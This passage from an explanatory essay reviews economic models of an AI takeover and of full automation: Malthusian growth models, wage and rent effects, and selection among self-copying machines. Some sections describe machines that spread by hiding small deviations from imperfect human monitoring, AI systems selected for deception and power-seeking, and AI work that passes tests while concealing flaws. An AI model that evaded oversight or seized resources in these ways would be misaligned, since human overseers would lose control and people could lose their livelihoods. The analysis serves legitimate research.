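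Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who in 2025 published rough estimates of deaths from an AI takeover, treats deaths during the takeover separately from deaths caused by industrial growth afterwards. Earth receives a tiny fraction of the Sun's output, so an AI system would give up little by leaving that sunlight to humans. This is relevant mainly to deaths from industrial growth, and only if the system can wait until it has access to the rest of the Sun's output.

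### Minds whose needs grow with supply

An AI system that cared about welfare in general, and not specifically about existing people, might have a different reason not to spare Earth. It might be able to produce much more welfare from the same sunlight by running digital minds. Shulman and Bostrom explain why digital minds could use resources so efficiently, though they don't discuss an AI takeover. They assume that suitably designed machines could be conscious and that their interests would matter morally.

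Digital minds might need less to live on than people, because they would have no use for food or housing. Shulman and Bostrom ask what would follow if the energy that keeps one person alive for a month could keep ten digital minds running for a year, which is 120 months of life in total. With enough hardware, a digital mind might also think thousands of times faster than a person, and so experience thousands of years of life in one calendar year. Designers could free it from boredom and most kinds of pain. People get less and less out of extra wealth, but a digital mind could keep buying faster hardware, with almost proportional gains until it approached the limits of the technology.

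Shulman and Bostrom call a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being a "super-beneficiary". The idea comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who used "utility monsters" to argue against utilitarianism. If a monster gains more from every sacrifice than others lose, utilitarianism seems to require them to sacrifice everything. Shulman and Bostrom argue that most other moral views face a similar problem. Anyone who thinks governments should help those who would benefit most, or that everyone has some claim on natural resources, would have to give digital minds a large share.

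Even if each digital mind wanted little, their combined demand could outgrow the supply of resources, because a digital mind can be copied as soon as hardware is available. The population could grow until it ran out of resources, with wages falling to the machines' subsistence level, which might be too low for people to live on. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that claims to public support would become "effectively insatiable". If the energy supply grew by 30 percent a year while the number of digital minds doubled every year, after ten years there would be about 14 times as much energy and 1,024 times as many minds, and the energy available per mind would be just over 1 percent of its starting level.

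The needs of digital minds are a difficulty for the abundance argument, whose first premise is that output can grow faster than human needs. The premise might be true of human needs but false of needs in general. This would not matter if digital minds were not conscious and had no power to press their claims. If they are conscious, one response would be to base each party's share on its bargaining power, which would limit digital minds to what they could negotiate. Shulman and Bostrom object that this comes very close to saying that might makes right, and it would leave people unprotected if digital minds became the stronger party. They recommend planning which kinds of digital minds to create. Limits on copying would matter as much as the design of each mind, because a fixed population with modest needs could share a growing supply without anyone becoming poorer.

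## Growth models in which a resource is fixed

Machines of any kind could multiply faster than the supply of land or energy, and digital minds are an extreme case. Economists use growth models to work out what would then happen to human incomes and population. They don't have to assume anything about what machines want, only that machines multiply when they get more than they need for upkeep.

### Korinek's model

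Korinek presented his model of humans and machines at a conference in January 2018. Slides seem to be its only public version, and they state the results without proofs, but the algebra is short enough to reconstruct. Both groups grow or shrink depending on what they absorb, which is consumption goods for people and investment for machines, such as electricity, repairs and replacement parts. If each member of a group absorbs x, the group's number L becomes

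L′ = G(x) × L

in the next period, where G is a growth function that rises with x.

The simplest version has a single good and one fixed resource. Output is

Y = T^α × (AₕLₕ + AₘLₘ)^(1−α)

- T is the amount of the fixed resource, such as land or energy.
- Lₕ and Lₘ are the numbers of humans and machines.
- Aₕ and Aₘ are their productivities, meaning how much work each human or machine does.
- α is a number between 0 and 1. In a competitive market it is the share of output that goes to the owners of the fixed resource as rent.

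The symbols sₕ and sₘ stand for the subsistence levels of a human and a machine. When a group's absorption is at its subsistence level, the group exactly replaces itself, so G equals 1.

The sum inside the brackets makes machines perfect substitutes for people. If a machine does the work of four people, an employer is indifferent between one machine and four people at the same total cost. The exponent produces diminishing returns, so when α is 0.5, doubling all labour on the same land raises output by only 41 percent.

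The economy can sustain a combination of humans and machines if output covers the subsistence of both:

sₕLₕ + sₘLₘ = Y

Korinek calls the efficient combinations of people and machines the Malthusian frontier. It runs from the most people the economy can support to the most machines it can support.

### When machines allow more people to live

Suppose there are no machines yet, and the human population is as large as the land can support. A new machine costs sₘ in upkeep and adds its marginal product, which is

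(1−α) × Aₘ × T^α × (AₕLₕ + AₘLₘ)^(−α)

The machine leaves something over for people only if this exceeds sₘ. In an economy without machines, sₕLₕ = T^α × (AₕLₕ)^(1−α), and dividing both sides by AₕLₕ gives T^α × (AₕLₕ)^(−α) = sₕ/Aₕ. The marginal product of the first machine is therefore (1−α)Aₘsₕ/Aₕ, which exceeds its upkeep if

(1−α)Aₘ/sₘ > Aₕ/sₕ

The ratio A/s measures how much work a human or machine does per unit of upkeep. To cover its upkeep, a machine must do twice as well as a person on this measure if α is 0.5, and 1.25 times as well if α is 0.2. This is because people in this economy live on the average product, which includes the land's share, whereas a machine's upkeep has to come from what it adds to output.

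Below the threshold, every machine reduces the number of people the economy can support. Above it, the first machines, which Korinek calls symbiotic, increase that number. Machines then compete with people only once there are so many that another would add less to output than its upkeep uses.

Machines might not stay above the threshold, because their upkeep could become more expensive. Pueyo points out that human bodies consist of easily available elements that follow relatively closed cycles, while most current machines use non-renewable materials that are becoming scarcer. If upkeep did become more expensive, machine productivity would have to rise faster than upkeep for machines to keep their advantage.

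### The same technology under different owners

Suppose α = 0.5, T = 1, Aₕ = sₕ = sₘ = 1 and Aₘ = 4. A machine then does the work of four people with the upkeep of one, which is well above the threshold of two.

Without machines, the frontier equation becomes Lₕ = √Lₕ, so the population is 1 in the model's units. Each person gets half of their subsistence from wages and half from rent, so even in this economy somebody without land couldn't live on their wage. If landowners spent all the rent on luxuries, the population would shrink to a quarter of that size, and the wage alone would then be enough to live on. This second case is closer to Korinek's account of the pre-industrial economy.

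If people own the land and can use machines, they add machines until the last one produces just its upkeep of 1. The marginal product of a machine is 2 ÷ √(Lₕ + 4Lₘ), so total labour must be 4 and output must be 2. Solving Lₕ + 4Lₘ = 4 and Lₕ + Lₘ = 2 gives 4/3 for humans and 2/3 for machines. The economy supports a third more people than before, but the human wage has halved to a quarter of subsistence. The other three quarters of each person's income come from rent.

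If machines own the land and fill the economy, Lₘ = √(4Lₘ), so there are 4 machines. They do the work of 16 people, and output is 4, twice as high as when people own the land. A human's wage is 0.5 ÷ √16, or 1/8 of subsistence. People and machines could also share the rent, which gives the combinations in between:

| Owner of the land | People's share of rent | Humans | Machines | Human wage ÷ subsistence |
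|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, without machines | 100% | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| People, with machines | 100% | 1.33 | 0.67 | 1/4 |
| Both | 56% | 1 | 2 | 1/6 |
| Both | 29% | 0.58 | 2.92 | 1/7 |
| Machines | 0% | 0 | 4 | 1/8 |

Technology is the same in the last four rows, so ownership alone determines whether the economy supports 4/3 units of people or none. People could give up 44 percent of the rent and still be as numerous as they were before machines arrived. But the wage is below subsistence in every row, so a person who owned no land would need support from others even in the economy that people own.

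Korinek's equations don't determine how quickly people without land would disappear, because he leaves the growth function general. In his later slides, *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents (AIAs)* (2019), he gives a specific function, in which a population that gets less than subsistence shrinks in proportion to the shortfall. If people had just enough children to replace themselves in good times, then at 1/8 of subsistence their number would fall by a factor of eight each generation, and eight billion people would be gone after eleven generations.

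This version is a caricature, and Korinek himself labels it as relevant to less developed countries. In rich countries, the food supply doesn't limit the number of births, and richer people don't generally have more children. Korinek and Stiglitz acknowledge this but argue that the population would decline without anyone starving if more and more people decided they couldn't give children the space, education and prospects they wanted for them.

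The model is more convincing if one holds the population constant and looks at living standards. Suppose one unit of people owns all the land and adds machines whenever doing so is profitable. When a machine does the work of 4 people, each landowner's income is 1.25 times subsistence. When it does the work of 40, income is 10 times subsistence, and at 400 it is 100 times. Meanwhile the wage falls from 1/4 of subsistence to 1/40 and then 1/400, so people who own no land cannot earn a living.

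### The long run and its exceptions

Korinek's general model allows for many goods and any production function. Its main result is that if machines keep becoming more productive, the human wage and the number of humans both tend to zero. In the worked example with machines owning the land, the wage is 1/(2Aₘ), so it halves whenever machine productivity doubles. Korinek lists three exceptions:

1. People stay at their end of the frontier, which means that AI systems have no property rights.
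2. AI systems have no use for any of the fixed resources that go into the goods people consume.
3. Human labour is essential to produce at least one good that AI systems can't do without.

In the example, continued human ownership protects the size of the human population but not wages. Machines could also acquire property without breaking any rules. In *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, Korinek (2018) mentions that they might accumulate resources by being more productive or more patient than people, or by outwitting them or using force. Korinek and Stiglitz expect that people would be tempted to sell. Suppose a field earns its human owner 1 a year and would earn a machine 2. At an interest rate of 5 percent, the field is worth 20 to the person and 40 to the machine, so both gain from a sale at 30. The seller's family stays better off if it invests the money well. If it spends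 the money, the next generation has only its wages, which is why Korinek and Stiglitz consider restricting such sales.

People and AI systems will probably compete for the same resources before long. People need land and energy for almost everything they consume, and machines can use both, even if they mostly use silicon at first, as Korinek and Stiglitz expect.

The exception for essential human labour doesn't apply to the worked example, because there a machine can do anything a person can. Korinek and Suh (2024) find that, in a model where tasks differ in complexity, wages may rise forever if there are always enough tasks too complex for machines, but full automation by definition leaves no such tasks. Machines wouldn't need humans as customers either. Korinek calls it a fallacy that an economy needs people to provide demand, since in his model machines can produce entirely for other machines.

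Korinek sees early signs of this process in the economy of 2018, such as rising prices for programmers and for land in Silicon Valley, and a declining share of income going to labour. In the second quarter of that year, Americans consumed at a rate of 13.9 trillion dollars a year, or 68 percent of output. Investment, which he counts as absorption by machines, was 3.6 trillion, or 18 percent. He thinks the investment figure severely understates what AI systems absorb, because national accounts treat most spending on them as a running cost. None of this is strong evidence for a race between humans and machines, because any technology boom would raise the price of programmers and nearby land, and the machines' owners invested in them for their own profit.

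### Lower wages and higher rents

Korinek and Stiglitz reach a similar result without assuming that the human population depends on income. In their model, output depends on the total labour of humans and machines and on some other input, such as capital or land. Adding one more machine makes labour less scarce, so wages fall. The new machine earns its marginal product, which is all the extra output, so the owners of the other input gain exactly what existing workers and machines lose.

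If the economy can make more of the other input, that input may grow along with the machines, and wages need not fall in the long run. If it cannot, Korinek and Stiglitz conclude that the fixed resource eventually limits growth, real wages fall, and the owners of the resource collect all the rents.

In the formula from the earlier example, one unit of people working on one unit of land produces an output of 1, half of which goes to wages and half to rent. Adding machines that do the work of three units of people doubles output to 2. Rent rises from 0.5 to 1, people's wages fall from 0.5 to 0.25, and the remaining 0.75 goes to the machines. Landowners gain twice as much as workers lose, so a tax on rent could compensate workers in full and leave landowners with half of their gain.

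Korinek and Stiglitz discuss the possibility that better use of land could make its fixed supply matter less. If other inputs are poor substitutes for land, land's share of income rises as it becomes the bottleneck, which gives inventors more and more reason to find ways of saving it. In the long run, all technological progress would be land-saving, and the rate of that progress would determine how fast the economy could grow.

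In Korinek's model, though, such progress wouldn't help people who own nothing for long. Making every hectare twice as productive has the same effect as doubling T. When machines own the land, their number then doubles from 4 to 8, total labour also doubles, and the human wage returns to 1/8 of subsistence. New land, power stations or asteroid mines would raise wages only until the machines multiplied enough to use them. More resources would help for longer if something else limited the number of machines, or if landless people received a share of the new rents.

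### When people own everything but cannot see what machines do

*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) describes an economy in which people are in danger even though they own all the property, which Korinek's result suggests would keep them safe. People own the firms and the electricity, and can unplug any machine. The danger comes from machines that put slightly too much of their output into copying themselves.

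The economy uses hardware and electricity to produce output, which can become consumption goods or new hardware. The supply of electricity is fixed because natural resources are limited. Hardware lasts one period, so some output must always go into replacing it. With H units of hardware and one unit of electricity, people can consume F(H, 1) − H, where F is total output.

Suppose that F(H, 1) = 4H ÷ (H + 1). With one unit of hardware, output is 2. One unit of output replaces the hardware and the other is left for people to consume, which is the most they can have with any amount of hardware. With three units of hardware, output is 3, and people consume nothing because all of it goes to replacing the hardware.

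Software determines how each machine divides its output. A machine of type h first makes h copies of itself, if it has enough electricity, and then uses whatever remains to make consumption goods. The copies inherit its software. The best machine for people makes exactly one copy, so that it replaces itself and produces as many consumption goods as possible. Ely and Szentes ask what happens if an error in the code creates a few machines that make slightly more than one copy.

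Ely and Szentes prove that if buyers know exactly what software each machine runs, there are prices at which none of these machines can spread. The market can value a machine at zero if it makes too many copies. In the example above, where electricity costs 1 per unit, a firm running a machine of type 1.5 would make one and a half worthless copies and, with its best choice of electricity, half a unit of consumption goods. It would lose half a unit, so it leaves the machine unplugged. Such transparency doesn't guarantee these prices, because the same economy could also reach a state in which all machines cost the same and the faster copiers take over.

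If buyers can't tell machines apart at all, they must pay the same price for each and give each the same amount of electricity. Machines that each make 1.1 copies of themselves then grow in number by 10 percent every generation, while ordinary machines only replace themselves.

Ely and Szentes are mainly interested in the case between these two, where buyers see how many copies a machine's producer made, but with some error. Suppose the error is at most 0.1 in either direction, so an ordinary producer, which makes one copy, can have any reading from 0.9 to 1.1. Suppose also that buyers scrap all machines from a producer with a reading above 1.1, which is the harshest response the market could make. Buyers then catch a machine that makes 1.01 copies only if the error is above 0.09, which seldom happens if errors near the limit are rare. For example, if the probability density of the errors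 falls in a straight line from its peak at zero to nothing at 0.1, they catch the machine 0.5 percent of the time. It makes 1 percent more copies than an ordinary machine and loses 0.5 percent of them, so it spreads. They catch a machine that makes 1.05 copies 12.5 percent of the time, so it dies out.

Better measurement doesn't solve the problem, because a small enough deviation still benefits the machine. If buyers measure ten times as accurately, a machine with 0.01 percent extra copies gets caught only 0.005 percent of the time. As the deviation shrinks, the machine's gain shrinks in proportion, but its losses shrink faster. The market therefore cannot keep the economy in the state that is best for people unless measurements are perfect.

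Ely and Szentes prove that the only stable outcome is one in which machines make only machines and people consume nothing. In the example, three units of hardware share the electricity, and each gets just enough to make one copy. A machine that made fewer copies would not replace itself, so it would disappear. A machine couldn't make more because it wouldn't have enough electricity.

The price of electricity in this outcome is zero. In Korinek's model, whoever owns the fixed resource collects the rent, but here people own it and receive nothing, because electricity no longer produces anything they want to buy. Korinek's exception for human ownership therefore holds only if people have legal title and can also find out what their machines do with the resources and respond to it.

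### How much depends on the assumptions

The claim that even tiny measurement errors are fatal depends on how those errors are distributed. Ely and Szentes assume that the probability density of the errors is continuous, so errors at the edge of the possible range almost never occur. If every error between −0.1 and 0.1 were equally likely instead, a machine that made 1.01 copies would get caught 5 percent of the time. It would lose more than it gained, so buyers could contain it by scrapping machines with suspicious readings. Real errors may be more like the ones Ely and Szentes assume, however.

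The theorem also gives no time scale. In the example with errors of up to 0.1, machines that make 1.01 copies grow by about 0.5 percent a generation, so they need about 2,800 generations to multiply a millionfold. With measurements ten times as accurate, the fastest-growing deviation would need about 276,000 generations. If a generation lasts several months, people would have time to notice the problem: centuries in the first case and many thousands of years in the second. The danger would be more urgent if buyers responded less harshly, measurements were poor, or software copied itself every few hours. Ely and Szentes also don't model how the economy would get from the first successful deviation to zero consumption.

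Machines in the model reproduce with little human involvement. They load their own code onto all the hardware they make, copying errors create new types, and people can't rewrite the software. At present, developers copy a trained model exactly and can check that the copy matches the original. Changes come mostly from training, and the developer decides which version to release. Ely and Szentes also consider a looser form of reproduction, in which AI systems help train their successors. A bias towards self-promotion could enter that process without any copying error, and it might be hard to find.

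The model has no regulator, and its firms respond only to prices. A regulator would face the same noisy readings but could use them better by averaging them across a line of machines, since all machines in a line run nearly the same code. If the errors were independent, the average of 10,000 readings would be about 100 times as accurate as a single one. The regulator would also gain more evidence against a line as the line grew. Regulating this way would require records of which machines came from which, and somebody with the authority to recall every machine in a line.

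The final outcome also requires electricity to have no use except in production. If people would pay even a little for electricity to heat their homes, its price couldn't fall to zero, and firms that made only machines would lose money. The economy might still drift away from the best outcome for people, but it couldn't settle at zero consumption. The model is therefore better evidence that markets can miss small, hidden distortions than that these distortions would eventually reduce consumption to zero.

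### Natural selection among AI systems

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, made a broader evolutionary argument in 2023. AI systems meet the conditions for natural selection because they differ from one another, new ones inherit traits from old ones, and some spread more widely than others. Competing companies and armed forces will tend to adopt the systems that give them an advantage and let those systems make more decisions. Hendrycks expects this to favour systems that deceive people and gain power, even if no developer wants them. Ely and Szentes point out in a footnote that he emphasises the advantage AI systems may have over humans, whereas the machines in their model assist people in production and never compete with them directly.

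The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich object that selection doesn't always produce selfishness, because the result depends on who or what does the selecting. Wild animals evolve to look after themselves because nobody chooses which of them will reproduce. Breeders have made dogs tamer than wolves by making that choice. In the same way, developers and customers may prefer obedient AI systems and abandon the others, even in a ruthless market. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems could become very dangerous if they went feral and reproduced without human supervision.

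This is a good objection to the claim that competition alone would make AI systems grab resources, and it fits the present industry, in which companies decide which models to train and run. But breeders can only select for what they notice. Some have bred flat-faced dogs because buyers liked the look, and many of these dogs have trouble breathing. Similarly, the machines in Ely and Szentes' model spread because buyers try to select the right ones but can't see small differences. Domestication is therefore less reassuring for subtle traits than for obvious ones.

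*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) works out when selection would favour AI systems that help people. In its model, an AI system can use all its resources to replicate or use a fraction of them to provide a service to humans. Helping people in general gives a line of AI systems no advantage over competing lines, which benefit just as much from a thriving human population. Selection favours helping only if people favour the systems that help them. Lo and Zhao consider failures, such as a fault in shared code, that hit every copy in a line at once and leave the copies needing people to restore them.

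If a failure occurs with probability p in each generation and people offer no other rewards, the share of helpful behaviour that selection favours is

f = p/c − (1−p)(1−s)/(2s−1) − (1−p)(hₐ/hₕ)/(2s−1)

or zero if this is negative, and one if it is greater than one. Here s is the probability that people restore a helpful copy, and 1−s is the probability that they restore an unhelpful one. The ratio hₐ/hₕ compares the line's own capacity to restore its copies with the human capacity to do so. The formula applies when s is above one half. If people restore both kinds of copy equally often, selection favours no help at all.

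Suppose failures occur in 2 percent of generations and helping takes 5 percent of resources. If people always restore the right copies and AI systems can't restore themselves, selection favours helpful behaviour 40 percent of the time. This falls to 28 percent if people restore the right copies only 90 percent of the time, and to zero if their accuracy is below about 78 percent. Even with perfect accuracy, it falls to zero once AI systems' capacity to restore themselves reaches about 41 percent of people's capacity to restore them.

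Lo and Zhao's model shows that the breeder's choice can work through ordinary self-interest but may not last. Checking which systems are helpful takes effort and benefits everyone, so each person has a reason to leave it to others. As AI systems multiply, people's limited capacity for repairs has to cover more of them. Even if selection still favours some help, that help may not be enough to stop the human population from shrinking. If AI systems can't restore themselves at all, however, a shrinking human population weakens them too, and under the model's assumptions the number of people never falls to zero. This is the one safeguard Lo and Zhao find, and it resembles Korinek's exception for essential human labour.

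All these numbers follow from assumed values for failures, costs and accuracy that nobody has measured for real AI systems. The model also assumes that unhelpful AI activity harms people and becomes more harmful as AI systems outnumber them. Because it assumes this harm, the model can't show that selection would lead to it, only when selection would favour enough help to prevent it.

### Human attention as the fixed resource

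If people have to check what machines do, the time they have for checking may become the resource that limits the economy. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) models this problem. AI systems become cheaper as computing power grows, but human time is fixed and checking AI output remains slow. Firms have an incentive to use unchecked output because they keep the savings while other people bear part of the risk.

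Some of this unchecked work uses up real resources without giving people what they wanted. Catalini and colleagues give the example of computer code that passes every test but contains a hidden weakness. They define the amount of such work as

X = (1 − τ)(1 − s)L

where L is the amount of work AI systems do, s is the share that people can verify, and τ measures how closely the systems follow human intentions, from 0 to 1. If AI systems do 100 units of work, people can verify 60 of them, and τ is 0.9, then X is 4. If the systems do 1,000 units and people can still verify only 60, X rises to 94. The work has grown tenfold and the waste more than 23-fold, although the systems are no less faithful than before. Catalini and colleagues expect τ to fall as well, because systems drift away from people's intentions when nobody corrects them.

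The waste then reduces what is left for people and for investment:

change in capital = output − human consumption − X − depreciation

Catalini and colleagues call this a predator-prey model, with X feeding on the economy's surplus. Measured output could grow rapidly while consumption fell, as in Ely and Szentes' economy full of machines. AI systems with similar training may miss the same mistakes, so having them check one another may not solve the problem, even though it would look cheap. Catalini and colleagues think society could avoid the problem by investing in better verification, and the extra output could then pay for much higher human consumption.

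Whether X is a loss depends on whose welfare counts. Catalini and colleagues give X a weight λ in their measure of social welfare. If λ is 0, AI systems are tools, and the resources they absorb for purposes nobody intended are wasted. If λ is 1, AI systems are humanity's successors, and their use of those resources is legitimate consumption. The choice of λ is another form of the disagreement about digital minds, which an equation can't resolve.

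The comparison with predators is also loose. In the standard biological model, foxes starve when they have eaten too many rabbits, so the rabbits can recover. The capital equation subtracts X, but no term in the formula for X directly reduces X when the surplus runs low. Without such a term, these two equations can't show whether the waste would level off or use up the whole surplus.

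## Growth models in which machines multiply output

In the models so far, some input stays fixed, such as land, electricity or the time people have for checking. If the economy could make more of every input except people, wages wouldn't have to fall to zero and might even rise, but workers would receive a shrinking share of output.

### What a worker is worth once computers can do the job

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, describes an economy with two inputs, human labour and computing power. Work that takes a person one hour takes α units of computing power, where α might be small for bookkeeping and very large for psychotherapy. The amount of each kind of work is

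X = L + Q/α

where L is the human labour that goes into it and Q is the computing power. Restrepo assumes that α eventually becomes finite for every kind of work, which makes full automation possible, and that total computing power grows without limit. For physical work he treats Q as a bundle of computing power and energy, so the model also assumes that the energy supply can keep growing.

Computers don't necessarily take over every job, because computing power used for one job can't be used for another at the same time. Work is essential, or a "bottleneck" in Restrepo's term, if output can grow forever only if the amount or value of that work also grows without limit. Producing energy and delivering goods are likely examples. Work is supplementary if its amount can stay fixed without holding back growth or becoming extremely expensive. Restrepo suggests hospitality, literature and perhaps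 academic economics as examples.

If only people did some essential job, the amount of it would stay fixed while everything else grew, and its price would rise until automating it paid. Computers therefore end up doing at least part of all essential work. From then on, an hour of human labour is worth exactly the computing power it saves. If all work is essential, output becomes

Y = A × (Q + C)

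Here Q is the economy's total computing power, A is the output from one unit of it, and C is the computing power it would take to replace the whole workforce. For example, suppose that A is 2 and that replacing each of 100 workers would take 10 units of computing power:

| Computing power | Output | Wage per worker | Labour's share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4,000 | 20 | 50% |
| 99,000 | 200,000 | 20 | 1% |
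| 999,000 | 2,000,000 | 20 | 0.1% |

Workers are no poorer in the last row than in the first, but they have become economically unimportant. This is also true of people who do supplementary work. Their jobs may be secure, but their wages can't keep up with output, because firms would replace them if they earned more than their replacements would cost.

Labour's share could take a while to fall. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations a second, and that all the world's computers together performed about 10²¹ as of 2023. On those estimates, eight billion brains had between 80,000 and 8 million times the capacity of all those computers. If replacing a person took as much computing power as a brain has, computing power would have to double 16 to 23 times before labour's share fell to a half. But most jobs probably don't need a whole brain's worth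 of computing, since brains are very inefficient at tasks such as arithmetic.

Restrepo also considers what happens if computers do scientific research. If computing power grows at a rate g, technology improves at a rate g/β, where β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Output grows at the sum of the two rates. At 30 percent growth in computing power and a β of 3, technology improves by about 10 percent a year and output grows by about 40 percent. Although labour's share still tends to zero, wages also rise in this version because better technology makes every unit of computing power, and so every worker, more productive.

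### Why average wages could end up higher

Restrepo proves that total wages never fall below their level before automation. He imagines sending a representative tenth of the workforce to a zone without AI, where they work as they did before. If doubling all kinds of work doubles output, these workers produce a tenth of the old output there. A competitive market puts workers where they add most to output, so they must add at least that much in the AI economy. Their wages equal what they add, so on average they can't earn less than before.

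The guarantee covers workers as a group. Suppose an economy has 100 carers and 25 engineers, and its output is twice the square root of the product of care and engineering. Output is 100, half of which goes to each group, so a carer earns 0.5 and an engineer earns 2. Then computers become able to do both jobs, with one unit of computing power replacing one worker of either kind. Once computing power is plentiful, everyone earns 1. Total wages rise from 100 to 125 and carers' pay doubles, but engineers' pay halves because their skill is no longer scarce.

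How suddenly this happens depends on what is holding automation back. If firms know how to automate a job but lack the computing power, they automate it gradually and workers have time to switch. If firms have plenty of computing power but need better algorithms, wages can drop as soon as somebody develops them.

The proof also requires that workers in the zone don't need anything else that AI firms want. The model contains no land, and its starting economy has no machines, so people produce everything using only their labour and receive all of it as wages. Real workers need buildings, tools, energy and land. Restrepo acknowledges that the argument breaks down if other resources are finite, because the zone would have to compete for them. He replies that AI would help expand the supply of land and energy, and that even if it didn't, wages and land rents together would still rise. That was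 true in the earlier example of people and machines sharing one unit of land, where wages fell from 0.5 to 0.25 but wages and rent together rose from 1 to 1.25. Landowners received the gain, while tenants received only the lower wage.

### A race between automation and investment

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) divides all work into small tasks and ranks them by complexity. In the paper, artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do everything people can. Machines in the model can do every task below some level of complexity, and this level rises over time. The tasks complement one another, so the economy can't make up for a shortage of one by doing more of another.

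Automation then affects wages in two ways. It makes the economy more productive, which raises demand for the tasks only people can do, but it also crowds workers into fewer tasks. Labour stays scarce, and earns more than capital, only if

K/L > Φ/(1 − Φ)

where K is the amount of capital, L is the number of workers and Φ is the share of tasks that machines can do. One unit of capital here does as much of an automated task as one worker. The economy needs more than 1 unit of capital per worker when machines can do half of all tasks, more than 9 when they can do 90 percent, and more than 99 when they can do 99 percent. Investment therefore has to race ahead of automation to keep wages up. When machines can do everything, no amount of capital is enough.

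Wages can collapse well before that. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, with ten units of capital per worker and tasks that are strong complements, wages rise to nearly seven times their starting level as machines take over the first 83 percent of tasks. Wages then fall about 85 percent from that peak by the time machines have taken over 91 percent, so the earlier rise would be a poor basis for a forecast.

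Korinek and Suh simulate several possible futures. Wages rise forever if enough tasks always stay too complex for machines. If machines can do every task within 5 or 20 years, output grows about ten times as fast as it would otherwise, but wages collapse. If a burst of automation leaves a long tail of difficult tasks, wages collapse but recover later, once investment has caught up.

Restrepo's model reaches the same end state as Korinek and Suh's. In both, output becomes a simple sum of what machines and people contribute, and the wage settles at a constant. In Korinek and Suh's model, this constant is exactly what workers earned before machines could do anything. The results seem to contradict each other because Restrepo compares the final wage with that starting point, whereas Korinek and Suh compare it with the peak along the way. The comparison with the peak is more relevant to people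 living now, whose wages already reflect two centuries of machines making scarce labour more valuable.

### When land or factories can't keep up

In January 2025 Matthew Barnett made the case for much lower wages in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*. He uses a standard production function, to which the following example gives illustrative numbers:

Y = A × L^0.6 × K^0.3 × W^0.1

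L is labour (including the work AI systems do), K is other capital such as factories and railways, W is land, and A is the level of technology. The wage is labour's marginal product, so it is proportional to L^(−0.4) × K^0.3 × W^0.1.

In the short run, AI workers might multiply much faster than everything else. The world's computing power has been doubling every few years, while doubling the American railway network would be a huge project. If labour grew a hundredfold and nothing else changed, wages would fall by 84 percent. Barnett thinks such a fall is possible but not certain, because AI systems could also help to build factories and invent better technology.

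In the long run, the number of factories can grow in step with labour, but the amount of land stays fixed. If labour and capital both grow a thousandfold on the same land, wages fall by half. A doubling of technology would cancel this out, so a fixed resource that receives only a tenth of output does little to hold wages down. Barnett's pessimism therefore depends on improvements in technology eventually running out, which he supports with an argument much like Karnofsky's about the number of atoms.

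Wages fall much further when measured in land. In the same example, rents rise about 500-fold, so a wage that buys half as many goods as before rents only a thousandth as much land. Better technology doesn't change that ratio in this model, because it raises wages and rents in proportion. It helps only if it lets people live and grow food on less land. The wage could therefore be too low for somebody who had to rent a home and a field. Barnett describes a similar scenario, in which a huge population of AI systems makes land so expensive that people can't earn enough to eat.

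He thinks there is about a one in three chance that wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years, and about a two in three chance within 100 years. These are personal guesses, in which he also allowed for laws that protect human workers and customers who prefer human workers.

Barnett and Restrepo disagree about the sum of the exponents on labour and capital in the production function. If the sum were 1 instead of 0.9, multiplying both inputs by 1,000 would leave wages unchanged. A sum of 1 means constant returns to scale, which holds if labour and capital are the only scarce inputs. If land or some other fixed resource also matters, the sum is less than 1 and returns are decreasing.

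### Returns to scale are only part of the answer

The economist Philip Trammell examines this assumption in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Trammell shows that the effect of full automation on wages depends on returns to scale and on how closely machines resemble workers. Suppose there is one worker, and measure machine work in units of what that worker does. Three of his production functions give these wages:

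| Assumptions | No machines | 100 units of machine work | 10,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect substitutes, constant returns | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Slightly different from workers, constant returns | 1 | 11 | 101 |
| Perfect substitutes, decreasing returns | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.005 |

In the second row, machines can produce output without people, but people still add something that machines lack. Wages rise a hundredfold even as labour's share of output falls to 1 percent. If returns were decreasing and machines differed slightly from workers, wages could rise or fall.

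In an economy with constant returns, a person's pay doesn't have to fall even if a robot could do the same job for a kilowatt-hour of electricity. A kilowatt-hour that can do a day's work becomes very valuable, and the owners of power stations can charge accordingly. The common argument that nobody would pay the person a decent wage leaves out this rise in the price of electricity. Many robots entering a single industry would lower wages in that industry, but wages wouldn't necessarily fall across the whole economy.

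Trammell also corrects the opposite mistake, common among economists, of assuming that constant returns must protect wages. Workers are productive partly because of their tools, so wages can fall if firms find better uses for that capital. Suppose output is the square root of the product of tools and labour. A worker with 16 units of tools produces 4 and earns 2. If a robot that does everything the worker does costs 1 unit of capital, the owners turn 7.5 units of tools into robots, output rises to 8.5, and the wage falls to 0.5. If each robot cost 100 units instead, nobody would build any until each worker had 100 units of tools, and by then the wage would be 5.

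The second result fits Restrepo's conclusion that wages depend on the cost of replacing a worker. But the first shows that his guarantee that people won't earn less than they could without machines might be worth little. In this economy people without any tools produce nothing, so the guaranteed minimum is zero. In another of Trammell's examples, one sector uses only machines and the other uses machines and people. As the machine-only sector becomes more productive, it draws capital away from the workers, and wages fall towards zero even with constant returns and an unlimited supply of capital. Wages rise only if the technology that helps workers also improves fast enough.

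Trammell's analysis suggests that the long-run wage in Korinek and Suh's model is arbitrary. They calculate it by fitting a production function to today's economy, then making machines more and more like workers while holding another parameter fixed. Trammell argues that they could just as well have held a different combination of parameters fixed, and that some combination would produce any wage, however high or low. The model can show that wages would stop growing under full automation, but not whether they would stop at a comfortable level.

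He considers constant returns a reasonable approximation near current conditions, because natural resources receive only a small share of output. That small share is good evidence about an economy two or three times as large as today's, but much weaker evidence about one thousands of times as large, where land or energy might become the main bottleneck.

### Comparative advantage

A standard reply to fears about wages is that people will always have a comparative advantage in something. This is the ability to produce a good at a lower cost in other goods forgone, even when worse at producing everything. Suppose a machine and a person can each spend a day on repairs or on growing grain:

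| | Repairs in a day | Or grain in a day | Grain forgone per repair |
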